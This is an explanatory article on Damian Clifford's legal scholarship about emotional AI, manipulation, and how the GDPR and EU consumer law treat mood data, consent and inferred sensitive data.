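# Damian Clifford on emotional AI, data protection and AI regulation

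## Clifford's career and his argument about emotion and manipulation

Damian Clifford is a legal scholar who works on data protection, privacy and the regulation of technology. Much of his research concerns emotional AI, technology that its makers say can detect, classify and respond to people's emotions. He has examined how far European law lets companies use it to sell things, and what happens to consumer protection when a seller can read a buyer's mood.

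Clifford took a master's degree in law at University College Cork and joined the law and technology centre at KU Leuven, in Belgium, in July 2014. He defended his doctoral thesis there, *The Legal Limits to the Monetisation of Online Emotions*, on 3 July 2019. That year he told the Information Law and Policy Centre in London that he was an honorary fellow at Melbourne Law School and wanted to look beyond the "EU bubble". According to the London School of Economics (LSE), he was a postdoctoral fellow at the Australian National University in 2020 and a senior lecturer there from 2021 to 2025. He has been an assistant professor at LSE since September 2025.

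Clifford has written or edited three books. He edited *Data and Private Law* (2023), on what private law can add to data legislation, with Jeannie Marie Paterson and Kwan Ho Lau. He wrote *Data Protection Law and Emotion* (2024) alone, and it defends the value of giving people some control over data about them. He wrote *Data Rights in Transition* (2025), a history of data rights, with Rachelle Bosua, Jing Qian and Megan Richardson.

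### Emotional AI and the Facebook experiment

Emotional AI grew out of affective computing, a branch of computer science that Rosalind Picard named in the 1990s. In a typical system, a camera, microphone or other sensor records a person's face, voice, pulse or eye movements, though some systems use typed text or clicks instead. A machine-learning model trained on examples with labels such as "angry" or "happy" then gives each new input the label that fits it best. Other software acts on the label, for example by dimming the lights, warning a tired driver or choosing an advertisement. Whether the labels match what people feel is disputed.

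Clifford concentrates on advertising and marketing, and calls the commercial use of detected emotions "emotion monetisation". He points out that a company that already reads moods as a feature of a car or a smart home needs only a small technical step to use the same readings for marketing. *Constitutional Challenges in the Emotional AI Era* (Valcke, Clifford and Dessers, 2021), a chapter that draws heavily on the thesis, gives the example of Piccadilly Lights, the advertising screens in central London. Until September 2018, cameras there estimated the age, sex and mood of people in the crowd so that the operator could adjust what the screens showed.

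The best-known attempt to shift moods on a large scale was an experiment on Facebook's news feed. In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) tested whether emotions spread between people who never meet face to face. Kramer worked at Facebook, the other two at Cornell University. For one week in January 2012, they altered the feeds of 689,003 users. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one word from a standard list of emotional words. The researchers withheld a share of the positive posts from some users and a share of the negative posts from others, while control groups lost a matching share of posts at random.

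Hancock told Social Work Today (2014) that people who saw less positive content went on to use more negative words in their own updates, and people who saw less negative content used more positive ones. The shifts were at most about one word in a thousand. The journal's editors later published an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* because critics had questioned whether users had given informed consent or had any chance to opt out. Valcke and colleagues are not quite right to describe the aim as finding out whether emotional posts were more engaging. The researchers showed that a platform can sort content by its emotional tone and very slightly change what its users express, but they did not measure feelings or purchases.

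### Two European laws

Clifford's analysis relies mainly on two EU laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, covers almost any handling of information about an identifiable person, the "data subject". The "controller", the body that decides why and how to process the data, needs a legal ground such as the person's consent. It must also act fairly and transparently and honour the person's rights, such as the rights to access their data, have it erased and object to its processing.

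The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 forbids businesses from using misleading, aggressive or otherwise unfair practices towards consumers. Its Annex I, the "blacklist", names practices that are unfair in all circumstances. For practices not on the list, judges usually ask how they would affect an "average consumer", whom they assume to be reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. Clifford often writes of the "citizen-consumer", because the same person holds fundamental rights and buys things.

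### The argument from emotion

Clifford's argument comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. Emotions shape people's decisions, including decisions to buy things and to hand over data.
2. Consumer and data protection law rests on the assumption that people with the right information will choose by reason.
3. Companies that can detect emotions in real time can fit their persuasion to a customer's state at that moment.

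Conclusion: safeguards that depend on informed choice protect people less well than they used to.

Clifford concludes that emotion detection "may challenge" the rationality paradigm, his name for the working assumption that informed people decide by reason, separately from emotion.

The claim that emotions shape decisions has the strongest support. Clifford relies on a 2015 review by the psychologist Jennifer Lerner and colleagues, who distinguish emotions caused by the decision itself, such as anger at a dishonest seller, from emotions caused by something else. Some research suggests that the second kind, such as gloom after bad weather or a lost match, also affects unrelated decisions. People in a good mood also tend to be easier to persuade, because they rely more on mental shortcuts.

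Clifford follows the philosopher Martha Nussbaum in treating emotions as appraisals, conscious or not, of how a situation bears on a person's goals. Fear of a dog, for instance, contains the judgement that the dog is dangerous. An emotion can therefore be part of someone's reasoning and still lead to a poor choice, because the judgement it contains may be false. In a later chapter, *Citizen-consumers in a Personalised Galaxy*, Clifford (2020) opens with the Jedi master Yoda's warning that fear leads to the dark side, likens Jedi teaching to Stoicism, and asks whether anyone can in practice separate emotion from reason.

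The legal scholar Eric Posner argues, by contrast, that people can still choose rationally when they are emotional. He says an angry person acts consistently on temporary preferences, and most people know their own tempers well enough to plan around them. Clifford replies by citing research that people can usually predict whether an event will make them feel good or bad, but misjudge how strongly and for how long, which makes such planning unreliable.

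Clifford cites the legal treatment of "puffery", the exaggeration that advertisers may lawfully use, as evidence that European law assumes people choose rationally. He takes an example from the scholars Mateja Durovic and Hans Micklitz. A baker may advertise "the tastiest pie in the world", because nobody can check the claim and nobody should take it literally. But "the cheapest pie in town" is a factual claim about price, which can be checked. Consumer law regulates checkable claims but largely leaves alone the music, images and boasts through which advertisers do much of their persuading.

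In the 2015 *Teekanne* case, about the packaging of a fruit tea, the EU's Court of Justice held that an accurate list of ingredients may fail to correct a false impression given by the rest of the packaging. Clifford regards this as a small step towards taking account of the psychology of real shoppers. Consent under the GDPR also assumes an individual who reasons much like the average consumer, though he thinks controllers have to do more to make themselves understood than the average-consumer standard would demand.

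Detecting emotion in everyday life, then, is new. Advertisers have always appealed to emotion, and they have measured it in laboratories for decades. Clifford borrows the idea of "market manipulation" from the American scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar, who argue that market incentives will push companies to exploit any bias in human judgement that can raise profits. Devices that register a customer's mood would let companies do this one person at a time. Clifford's argument depends most on this premise, which also has the least evidence behind it. If emotional advertising already worked well without detection, the argument requires detection to make it more effective, and how much more is an empirical question.

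### Rationality as a "functional fiction"

Clifford keeps the legislators' assumption that people choose rationally, even if nobody decides without emotion. He calls rationality a "functional fiction", a phrase he borrows from the legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy. Lawmakers treat people as able to decide for themselves, knowing that this is not quite true, because otherwise someone else would have to decide for them.

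David Arkush, an American legal scholar, is more willing to abandon the fiction. Under what he calls "emotion realism", lawmakers would stop opposing emotion to reason, study what actually makes people happy, and encourage some influences on choice while weakening others. Clifford objects that the state would then have to decide what each person's welfare consists of, and that legislators have emotions too. This is a good objection to giving the state the whole task, but it has less force against Arkush's more modest suggestion that lawmakers re-examine advertising law and treat certain practices as unfair. Clifford shares that view, provided that lawmakers intervene with care.

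Clifford worries that rationality, a fiction people keep because it is useful, may become "dysfunctional", meaning that it no longer achieves its aims. But that definition does not establish how anyone would recognise when this happens.

Clifford turns to Joseph Raz, the philosopher of law who wrote *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), for an account of what the law should protect. Raz describes the autonomous person as part author of his own life. Such a life requires adequate mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from the will of others. Leaving people alone will not secure all three conditions, so the state sometimes has to act. Raz also holds that manipulating people interferes with their autonomy in much the same way as coercing them.

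Raz's idea of autonomy appeals to Clifford because it includes a freedom to be irrational. Someone who buys an expensive coat on a whim is still running her own life, but she may not be if a shop steered her into buying it by playing on her low spirits, because she has then lost some of her independence. Raz is an awkward choice for Clifford, though, because he is a perfectionist. He thinks that the state may favour worthwhile options over worthless ones, which is close to the judgement about welfare that Clifford will not entrust to Arkush's legislators. Clifford tries to avoid this problem by confining the state to maintaining market conditions in which people can choose.

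### Where persuasion becomes manipulation

Clifford defines manipulation narrowly, as "disabling the capacity of individuals to choose" even when they are trying to make what they consider the correct decision. He adopts this definition for the thesis and leaves a fuller account to research across several disciplines.

Four cases that Valcke and colleagues take from the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein show how narrow Clifford's definition of manipulation is. A car maker's advertisement shows a sleek couple stepping out of a car on the way to a glamorous party. A government puts frightening pictures of disease on cigarette packets. A politician circulates unflattering photographs of an opponent. A legislature makes everyone an organ donor unless they opt out. Sunstein suggests that a statement or action is manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity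 for reflective choice. The car advertisement may be manipulative by that test, since the party gives a buyer no information about the car. The cigarette packet is harder to classify, because the picture frightens people but also conveys something true about smoking. None of the four is manipulation by Clifford's definition, since, for example, the viewer can still compare cars and the citizen can still opt out.

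Clifford concedes that his definition of manipulation would exclude nearly all existing advertising, and probably most advertising that uses detected emotions. He writes that even a company that could predict a customer's emotional state with complete accuracy would not control the customer, because the reason for a mood matters at least as much as the mood. Someone grieving for a parent and someone whose team has just lost may both register as sad, but the same advertisement is unlikely to work on both. Online tracking is pervasive, but it does not give companies complete access to people's lives.

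Despite this concession, Clifford argues that the techniques could still have an appreciable, and potentially significant, effect on society if companies adopted them widely. A system can also learn from each response and adjust its next attempt. For support, he cites work from 2018 and 2019 by Christopher Burr, Nello Cristianini and James Ladyman on how software influences its users.

The Facebook experiment fits this reply fairly well. A change of one word in a thousand is negligible in one person's week, but Kramer and colleagues estimated that even their smallest effect would have corresponded to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in status updates in early 2013.

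Experiments on AI persuasion from 2025 give the reply more mixed support. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues had 900 people briefly debate either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. When the model knew basic facts about its opponent, such as age and political leaning, its odds of moving the opponent towards its side were 81% higher than a human debater's. Without those facts it had no clear advantage. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on almost 77,000 people and found that personalisation mattered much less than training and prompting a model to persuade. The most persuasive models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

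So AI can persuade on a large scale, as Clifford expected, but it is less clear that its persuasiveness comes from reading the individual. Both teams studied opinions, not purchases, and neither used detected emotions. A proper test would compare advertisements timed to a detected mood with the same advertisements shown at random times. If the greater danger turns out to be the sheer number of persuasive but inaccurate claims, existing rules against misleading practices address it in principle, at least where a business is selling something.

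Clifford's argument also has a conceptual gap. Even a million small influences do not make any one person unable to choose if each leaves the buyer free to refuse, so the societal harm Clifford describes is not manipulation in his own sense. He seems to accept this, since he writes that the effect on autonomy need not reach the manipulation of thought to have an impact on society, and he points to threatened social norms and the ways people develop and express their personalities. This harm is plausible, but the case for regulating it looks more like the case for controlling pollution than like Raz's case against coercion.

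### Are new rights the answer?

Several scholars have concluded that people need new fundamental rights against this kind of influence. Jan Christoph Bublitz, a German legal scholar, argues for a right to "cognitive liberty", or mental self-determination. Karen Yeung, in Britain, writes of "cognitive sovereignty". Shoshana Zuboff, the American scholar who wrote *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, wants a "right to the future tense", roughly the freedom to will one's own future. Rinie van Est and Joost Gerritsen of the Rathenau Institute, a Dutch research body, have suggested a right not to be "measured, analyzed or coached".

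Clifford is wary of creating new fundamental rights. Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights and Article 10 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights already protect freedom of thought, and he suspects that a new right would distract lawyers from working out what the existing one covers. He thinks adding rights too freely may also dilute the idea of a fundamental right. He wants to keep such rights distinct from the ordinary legislation that puts them into practice. The GDPR's right to erasure, for example, helps implement the broader right to data protection, and consumer law could similarly protect autonomy, if necessary by banning some uses of emotional AI. He finds it odd that the Rathenau authors propose two new rights and then ask the Council of Europe how these would fit inside existing ones.

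The best case for the new rights starts with the limits of existing ones. Bublitz observes that freedom of thought has mattered a great deal in theory but hardly at all in practice. Valcke and colleagues acknowledge that neither the Convention nor the Charter names a right to autonomy. The European Court of Human Rights protects autonomy through the right to private life, in cases about matters such as medical treatment and sexual orientation, and a court would have to extend those cases a long way to protect a customer whose mood a retailer had exploited. Zuboff, drawing on the philosopher John Searle, adds that people turn a basic freedom into a formal right only when it comes under systematic threat, so nobody has yet needed a right to breathe, for example. Data protection is a rough precedent for adding a right, since the Charter lists it separately from privacy and privacy does not seem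 to have suffered.

The weakest part of the proposals is their account of what a new right would cover. Yeung argues that the Convention protects people too little, but she does not spell out what cognitive sovereignty would include, and judges would have little to apply without a definition. Clifford's preference for specific rules is persuasive on this point, though the law could have both specific rules and a new right.

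In 2023 Clifford co-wrote the article *A Right of Social Dialogue on Automated Decision-Making*. According to LSE's summary, *Data Rights in Transition*, which he also co-wrote, argues that the next generation of data rights should come closer to capturing "the world's imagination", while keeping a practical focus on whether they work.

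## When the law protects data about emotions

A person can use the GDPR against a company that has read their mood only if the reading involves personal data. The strictest rules apply only if the data also fall into one of the special categories in Article 9, such as health data. In 2019, Clifford was fairly confident that most emotion monetisation involves personal data, but much less sure whether the data fall into the special categories.

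### Is an emotion reading personal data?

Article 4(1) of the GDPR defines personal data as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Almost anything counts as information. In *Nowak* (2017), a case about a marked exam script, the EU's Court of Justice held that the examiner's comments were the candidate's personal data. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains, the comments reflected an assessment of the candidate and could affect him. A machine's guess that someone is sad is also an assessment. The guess can be personal data even if it is wrong, since the GDPR requires controllers to correct or erase inaccurate personal data.

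According to guidance that European regulators issued in 2007, information "relates to" a person through its content, purpose or result. A person is identifiable if someone can single them out, with or without a name. An advertiser can single out a person by using a cookie to follow one browser from site to site.

In *Breyer* (2016), the Court considered websites that stored visitors' changing IP addresses. It held that an address can be personal data even if only the internet provider knows whose it is, as long as the website has a lawful and realistic way to find out. Clifford concludes that identifiability is a "dynamic notion", because data that are anonymous today may become identifiable as technology improves. A game that adapts to its player's mood plainly processes personal data, in his view, but systems that read crowds are harder to classify.

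The Piccadilly Lights cameras are the standard example. Their software inferred mood from whether a person seemed to be frowning or laughing, and it also detected age, sex, glasses and beards. The operator said it anonymised the faces immediately. Valcke and colleagues accept that this might make the practice comply with the GDPR, but they still find it ethically troubling. Häuselmann, Fosch-Villaronga and colleagues (2023) argue in *EU law and emotion data* that the GDPR did not apply to the billboard at all, because nobody in the crowd was identifiable. They add that some data protection authorities seem to take this view of such systems.

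That seems right for what the system kept, if the operator's account was accurate, because "Woman, about 30, smiling" does not identify a particular person. But a camera has to capture a face before software can discard it, and the GDPR's definition of processing includes collection. There is a good argument that the GDPR applied for that first moment, however short.

Clifford's approach also suggests a distinction between responding to a crowd and responding to one person. He thinks information becomes personal when someone uses it to single out an individual or affect that individual in particular. A giant screen tuned to the average mood of several hundred people does neither, but a bus shelter screen that changes its advertisement when one unhappy-looking passenger sits down arguably does both, even if it stores nothing.

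The Court returned to identifiability in *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks, had sent the consultancy Deloitte comments from a bank's former shareholders and creditors, with codes in place of names. The Court held that the comments related to the people who wrote them because they expressed those people's opinions. It also held that coded data are not automatically personal data for a recipient with no reasonable means of identifying anyone. By the same reasoning, a car maker that sends coded mood readings to an analytics firm is handling personal data, while the firm may not be. This fits Clifford's view that whether data are personal depends on the circumstances, though it also gives companies a reason to have separate organisations hold the mood data and the names.

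In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing a version of this rule into the GDPR, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Information would not be personal data for an organisation that could not reasonably identify the person, even if another organisation could. In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities urged Parliament and the Council to reject the change, which needs the approval of both. They argued that it went beyond the Court's rulings and would significantly narrow the concept of personal data. The effect on emotional AI would depend largely on whether singling out a device still counted as identifying its owner.

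### Why neither biometric nor health data fits

Classification matters because a company that wants to use special category data for marketing will almost always need explicit consent. With ordinary personal data, it can try to rely on other legal grounds.

Many systems analyse faces and voices, but their data do not necessarily get Article 9's protection for biometric data. A photograph of a face is ordinary personal data. It yields biometric data only once software turns it into something that can uniquely identify the person, such as a template for face recognition. Even then, Article 9 protects biometric data only when a controller processes them "for the purpose of uniquely identifying" someone, and software that measures a frown usually has another purpose.

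Legal scholars disagree about what counts as unique identification under Article 9. Els Kindt confines it to searching for one person among many. Catherine Jasserand also includes checking that a person is who they claim to be, as a passport gate does. Clifford reads it more widely than either, arguing that unique identification may be a by-product of some other purpose, because the other special categories depend on the nature of the data and not on what the controller wants from them. On his reading, Article 9 would cover a smartwatch that uses its owner's bodily signals to report her mood, but not an advertising network that sorts unnamed web users into mood groups. Clifford accepts that a narrower reading may be correct.

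Article 9 of the GDPR probably protects biometric data only when it is used to identify someone. Häuselmann and colleagues give the example of software that analyses a job candidate's expressions during a video interview. The employer knows who the candidate is because she gave her name, and the facial analysis adds only a mood. The same is true of Clifford's smartwatch example, where the owner's account, not her pulse, links the readings to her. The European Data Protection Board, which represents the national regulators, also took this view in its 2020 guidelines on video devices. It said that Article 9 does not apply to a shop's cameras that tailor advertisements to customers' age and gender if the system only classifies people and does not create templates to identify them.

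Clifford has a better argument based on health data. The GDPR defines them as data about physical or mental health that reveal something about a person's health status. The Court has read the category broadly since *Lindqvist* (2003), in which a web page mentioned that a woman had injured her foot. In 2015 the regulators advised that health data include conclusions about someone's health, accurate or not, and raw sensor data that could support such conclusions. They also noted that some authorities had counted data about "emotional capacity" as health data.

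A mood is not clearly a health condition. Clifford builds on an example from the regulators' advice, in which sad messages on a social network are not health data in themselves but become so if a company analyses them to find out whether the writer has depression. He then asks whether the same messages become health data if a company analyses them only to learn the writer's current mood and choose an advertisement. He gives no firm answer, but says that much will depend on the scale of the processing and on how many further steps separate the mood from a conclusion about health.

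Häuselmann and colleagues classify data by the type of sensor that collects it. They treat heart rate, skin conductance and brain activity as health data because the GDPR's recitals mention a person's "physiological" state, and they exclude faces, voices and text. This is easier to apply than Clifford's test, but the results are odd. If a watch and a webcam were both used to detect sadness in the same person, only the watch's measurements would get the stronger protection. Häuselmann and colleagues also conclude that the detected emotion itself is never special category data. That seems too strong, since a long enough record of low moods may reveal a good deal about someone's mental health.

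Steindl (2026), in *When Minds Are Turned Into Data*, considers text the most worrying gap because so many people now use large language models. She proposes a new special category of "mind data" to protect information about a person's state of mind, however a company obtained it. This would remove the odd difference in how the law treats the watch and the webcam. Lawmakers would still have to decide whether a film recommendation based on what someone enjoyed last week contains mind data.

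### When ordinary data reveal something sensitive

Article 9 also covers data "revealing" matters such as religion or political opinions. Companies rarely need to ask people about these. In 2018 the computer scientist José González Cabañas and colleagues showed that advertisers on Facebook could target people by "interests" closely tied to protected traits, including particular religions. Facebook denied that it was processing sensitive data, arguing that an interest in a religion is not a statement of belief.

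Clifford rejects Facebook's argument as contrary to the case law and to the aims of the GDPR. He distinguishes data that could be used to infer a sensitive trait from data processed in a way that reveals one, and would apply Article 9 to the resulting inference. He thinks it fairly uncontroversial that Article 9 applies when a company sets out to exploit a sensitive trait. He is more hesitant about applying it regardless of the company's intent, because so much data can reveal a sensitive trait. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards warned that this might mean "everything is special category data". But if Article 9 covered only explicit statements of sensitive traits, companies could avoid it by inferring the traits instead.

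In their 2022 chapter *Artificial intelligence and sensitive inferences*, Clifford, Richardson and Witzleb return to the problem of sensitive conclusions drawn from "seemingly anodyne" data. According to the law faculty of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, they consider why the law gives some categories of data extra protection and why those categories differ between countries. They treat the blurring of the line between ordinary and sensitive data as a question for policymakers.

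The Court of Justice has since gone further than Clifford was willing to in 2019:

- In *OT v Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), it held that publishing the name of an official's partner can amount to processing special category data, because the name may indirectly disclose sexual orientation.
- In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that Article 9 can cover records of visits to websites or apps connected with protected traits. It does not matter whether the information is correct or whether the company was trying to obtain it.
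- In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), it held that online orders for pharmacy-only medicines are health data even without a prescription, and even if the customer may be buying for someone else.

These rulings support Clifford's position over Facebook's, and they make it hard for a company to defend itself by saying it had no interest in the sensitive trait. An advertiser that keeps records of a customer's moods for months may hold health data even if it never looks for depression. A single smile probably reveals too little about health to count as health data, but the Court has not decided a case about emotion detection. In *Smart Inference-Driven Risks*, Hashish reviews the case law and finds that the definitions of personal and sensitive data overlap significantly, the blurring that worried Clifford.

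An early draft of the Digital Omnibus, leaked in November 2025, would have limited much of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a trait, undoing much of this case law. The Commission dropped this limit from its published proposal but included an exception for special category data that remain in AI systems despite developers' efforts to avoid or remove them.

### Are the definitions too wide to work?

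The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova, the best-known critic of the wide definition of personal data, warned in 2018 that data protection was becoming "the law of everything". Her example was a street where researchers combined weather readings with cameras and wifi sensors to study and influence how visitors behaved. She argued that even the weather readings could be personal data under the accepted tests. The GDPR's duties are too demanding for anyone to meaningfully uphold them for all information.

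Clifford replies with an imaginary driver, Philip, whose insurer uses local rainfall figures to help set his premium. These figures describe a place, so calling them personal data is "nonsense". The insurer creates personal data only when it combines the figures with Philip's details and infers that he is more likely to crash. Clifford points out that the definition of personal data refers to "a natural person", not to people in general.

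This answers the rainfall example well. It also explains why a trained emotion-recognition model may fall outside the GDPR even though each reading it produces about Philip is covered. However, the European Data Protection Board said in 2024 that a model can contain personal data if someone can extract that data from it. The answer also does not address Purtova's larger concern, because a law that covers only inferences still covers an enormous amount once companies draw them about everyone all the time.

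The objection has more force against a wide reading of Article 9, because that article starts from a prohibition. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Are AI Systems Incompatible With Data Privacy*, argue that systems built to predict people's behaviour inevitably learn to represent and use their political opinions, even when nobody designs them to. If that is enough for Article 9 to apply, many ordinary recommendation systems may be unlawful without explicit consent. The Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Rethinking Sensitive Data in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the GDPR's approach one of the most conservative and recommends changes that would make it easier to use sensitive data responsibly in AI. The centre belongs to the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, whose clients have an interest in the issue, but the difficulty exists regardless of that interest.

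Even so, the difficulty is easy to exaggerate. In *Countering Privacy Nihilism*, Engelmann and Nissenbaum (2025) examine the assumption that AI can infer "everything from everything". If it were true, any law based on categories of data would be untenable, but they resist that conclusion, as their title indicates. Emotional AI gives reason to doubt the assumption, because its makers have not shown that they can reliably infer even a passing mood from a face.

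### Wrong readings

Clifford's 2023 talk *Data Protection and (In)accuracy* used emotional AI as a case study in how the law should treat wrong inferences. According to the Institute for the Future of Work (IFOW), most commercial systems rest on a theory that the psychologist Paul Ekman popularised. It holds that people everywhere share a few basic emotions, usually listed as anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise, and express them through fixed signals. The theory suits engineers because it gives software a short list of labels.

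Other researchers have long disputed how far facial expressions are innate and whether anyone can accurately infer an emotion from them. A tear may mean grief, joy or boredom, depending on the context. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act itself acknowledges scientific limits to inferring emotions from biometric data. It also observes that an accurate record can support an unwarranted interpretation. For example, a camera may correctly record a frown, but the software may report anger when the person is only concentrating.

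Such mistakes can harm people. Philip's imaginary car monitors his emotions for safety, and his insurer uses the readings to set his premium, so he could pay more because of anger he never felt. A border guard or an employer who trusted a false reading could cause more serious harm.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and *Opinions can be Incorrect! In our Opinion* (2025) argues that this duty does and should extend to opinions and inferences. But the duty is hard to apply to probabilities. Suppose a system reports a 70% probability that a customer is sad, and 70% of the customers with this score are sad. The score is statistically sound, even though the system misjudges the other 30%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that the accuracy principle was not written for probabilities.

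The right to correct data helps little here. Häuselmann and Custers (2024) explain in *The Right to Rectification and Inferred Personal Data* that a person must supply objectively verifiable evidence that the replacement data are accurate. People rarely have such evidence of how they felt on a particular day. Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute note that rights over inferences often have to be balanced against a company's interests, such as protecting its trade secrets.

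A company could instead try to make its readings more accurate. But to tell grief from disappointment over a lost match, it would need to know what had happened to the person, perhaps from their messages, location or past moods. More accurate readings may therefore require more surveillance, which conflicts with the GDPR's principle that controllers should collect no more data than they need.

Accuracy would not necessarily make people more comfortable. *Privacy Leakage Through AI-mediated Analysis of Smartphone Data* (2026) asked people about inferences that AI had drawn from their phone data. When participants were uncomfortable with a correct inference, 65.3% of their explanations described the information as sensitive or private. Correctness did reassure some participants, and was cited in 33.6% of explanations for feeling comfortable, but it was also cited in 15.5% of explanations for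 feeling uncomfortable. The study was not specifically about emotion detection, but it suggests that people can object to an inference because it is correct.

People may also change their behaviour simply because they believe a machine is reading their emotions. Tech Policy Press' *How AI-Powered Emotional Surveillance Can Threaten Personal Autonomy and Democracy* warns of a "chilling effect" in which people suppress their emotions to avoid consequences such as losing a promotion. Häuselmann and colleagues suggest that feeling watched and classified can intimidate people into expressing themselves less. The effect does not depend on whether the readings are right or whether the GDPR applies to them, though its size is an empirical question. A passer-by at Piccadilly Circus who knew about the cameras could not check that the software had discarded the image of her face, so she might have kept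 her expression blank.

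## Consent, control and fairness

When the GDPR applies to a mood reading, the company needs a legal ground for processing the data. A business that wants to sell advertising can realistically use three of the GDPR's six grounds: the person consents, the processing is necessary for a contract with that person, or the business has a "legitimate interest" that the person's interests and rights do not override. Clifford, Graef and Valcke, in *Pre-formulated Declarations of Data Subject Consent* (2019), expected consent to be the usual ground for advertising based on tracking. A separate EU law on electronic privacy also generally requires consent before a company reads information stored on a customer's device.

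The Court of Justice has since made the other two grounds harder to use. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), it held that Facebook could not rely on its legitimate interests to personalise advertising without consent, and it doubted that personalisation was necessary for the contract with users. In *Mousse* (January 2025), it held that a French railway company did not need to know whether to call a customer "Monsieur" or "Madame" in order to sell a ticket, even if it wanted to personalise its messages. A seller would find it even harder to show that it needs to know a customer's mood.

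### The GDPR's conditions for consent

The GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, expressed through a statement or a clear action. In *Planet49* (2019), the Court held that a box the company has already ticked does not count. Article 7 adds further conditions:

- The company must be able to prove that the person consented.
- A written request for consent must stand apart from other matters and use clear, plain language.
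- The person can withdraw consent at any time.
- Anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether the company made a service depend on consent to processing that the service does not need.

Suppose Nora buys a voice assistant. During set-up it shows her forty pages of terms and a single button marked "I agree". A clause on page 31 lets the company estimate her mood from her voice and use it to choose the advertisements she hears. Her consent is almost certainly invalid, because the company did not separate the request from other matters and she never agreed specifically to the mood readings.

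The company could fix this with a separate box labelled "Use my mood to choose advertisements". But if the assistant will not work until Nora ticks it, it is not clear that she agreed freely. Clifford, Graef and Valcke's article is largely about such take-it-or-leave-it offers.

### What consumer law adds

Companies draft consent forms in advance because they cannot negotiate with millions of people, and the forms are too long for most people to read. In 2016 Norway's consumer authority staged a live reading of the terms of smartphone apps, which took about 32 hours.

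Recital 42 of the GDPR, an explanatory note that precedes the binding articles, cites the Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993 and says that a consent form drafted in advance "should not contain unfair terms". Under that directive, a term that the consumer did not negotiate is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance between the parties to the consumer's detriment. In *Aziz* (2013), a case about a Spanish mortgage, the Court told judges to ask whether a seller dealing fairly could reasonably assume that the consumer would have accepted the term in individual negotiations.

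That test suits Nora's case, because it is hard to imagine her agreeing, face to face with a salesman, to let a device she has paid for listen for sadness in her voice and use it to target ads at her.

Consumer law also offers different remedies. Helberger, Zuiderveen-Borgesius and Reyna (2025, first published 2017) point out that a company's failure to inform people properly may make its processing unlawful without settling what happens to the contract. Consumer law can give the buyer concrete rights against the seller, and consumer organisations can go to court. The German federation of consumer organisations sued Facebook, and in 2018 a Berlin court held that eight clauses in Facebook's terms were invalid, including one in which users agreed to let the company use their names and profile pictures in commercial content.

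However, judges applying the directive generally cannot review whether a price is fair, as long as the company states it in plain language. If personal data counts as the price of a free service, judges may be unable to review whether that exchange is fair. Clifford and colleagues find this odd, and think treating data as a price is hard to reconcile with the GDPR. When they wrote, the authorities were divided. Italy's consumer authority insisted that WhatsApp users' data had economic value, while the Berlin court let Facebook keep advertising itself as free.

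The EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019 gives contractual remedies to people who supply personal data instead of money, but it also states that personal data "cannot be considered as a commodity". The company that sold Nora the device would struggle to argue that data about her moods is the price, since she has already paid for it. A company that gave the assistant away would have a better argument, at least in countries that have not extended judges' powers to reviewing whether prices are fair.

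The legal scholar Dan Svantesson reads Recital 42 as making the GDPR a specialised guide to which terms about data are unfair. Clifford and colleagues think the GDPR and unfair terms law apply side by side, with separate tests. They cite the response to WhatsApp's 2016 privacy policy change, which let it share data with its owner, Facebook. Data protection regulators objected that users had received too little information and no real choice. The Italian authority, applying the rules on unfair terms, looked instead at matters such as which courts could hear disputes and when WhatsApp could cut off the service.

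This evidence is mixed. In a second decision that year, the Italian authority fined WhatsApp €3 million under the rules on unfair commercial practices for how it had obtained users' agreement to share data. Data protection regulators made a similar complaint. It is still safer to read the laws as separate, because a recital is not binding and the 1993 directive applies to consumer contracts with or without the recital.

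### The average consumer and the actual one

The standards of consumer law and data protection law clash most clearly over whom a judge should have in mind. Consumer law usually relies on the average consumer, while the GDPR protects each data subject. Clifford and colleagues argue that the GDPR places a "burden of care" on controllers, who have to consider people's interests and limitations. For example, when controllers give information to a child, they must make it suitable for a child.

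Suppose Nora's mother has just died, and the assistant advertises small luxuries on evenings when Nora sounds low. A judge who asks how the average consumer, who is not grieving, would respond may find the advertisements harmless, even though they work on Nora only because she is grieving. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive lets judges consider the average member of a group that a company targets, but people who sound sad on a particular evening would be an unusual group.

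The gap has narrowed from both sides. In *Compass Banca* (2024), about an Italian lender that sold insurance alongside personal loans, the Court accepted that cognitive biases can impair even an average consumer's decisions. Data protection regulators, who cannot check what each of a million users understood, say in their guidelines that a consent request should be easy for the average person to understand. Neither development gives judges a way to consider how a particular person felt at a particular time.

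### What competition law adds

Under Recital 43 of the GDPR, consent should not be a valid ground where there is a "clear imbalance" between the person and the controller. The GDPR does not explain how to recognise such an imbalance. Clifford and colleagues suggest borrowing from competition law, where authorities already have methods for deciding whether customers have alternatives.

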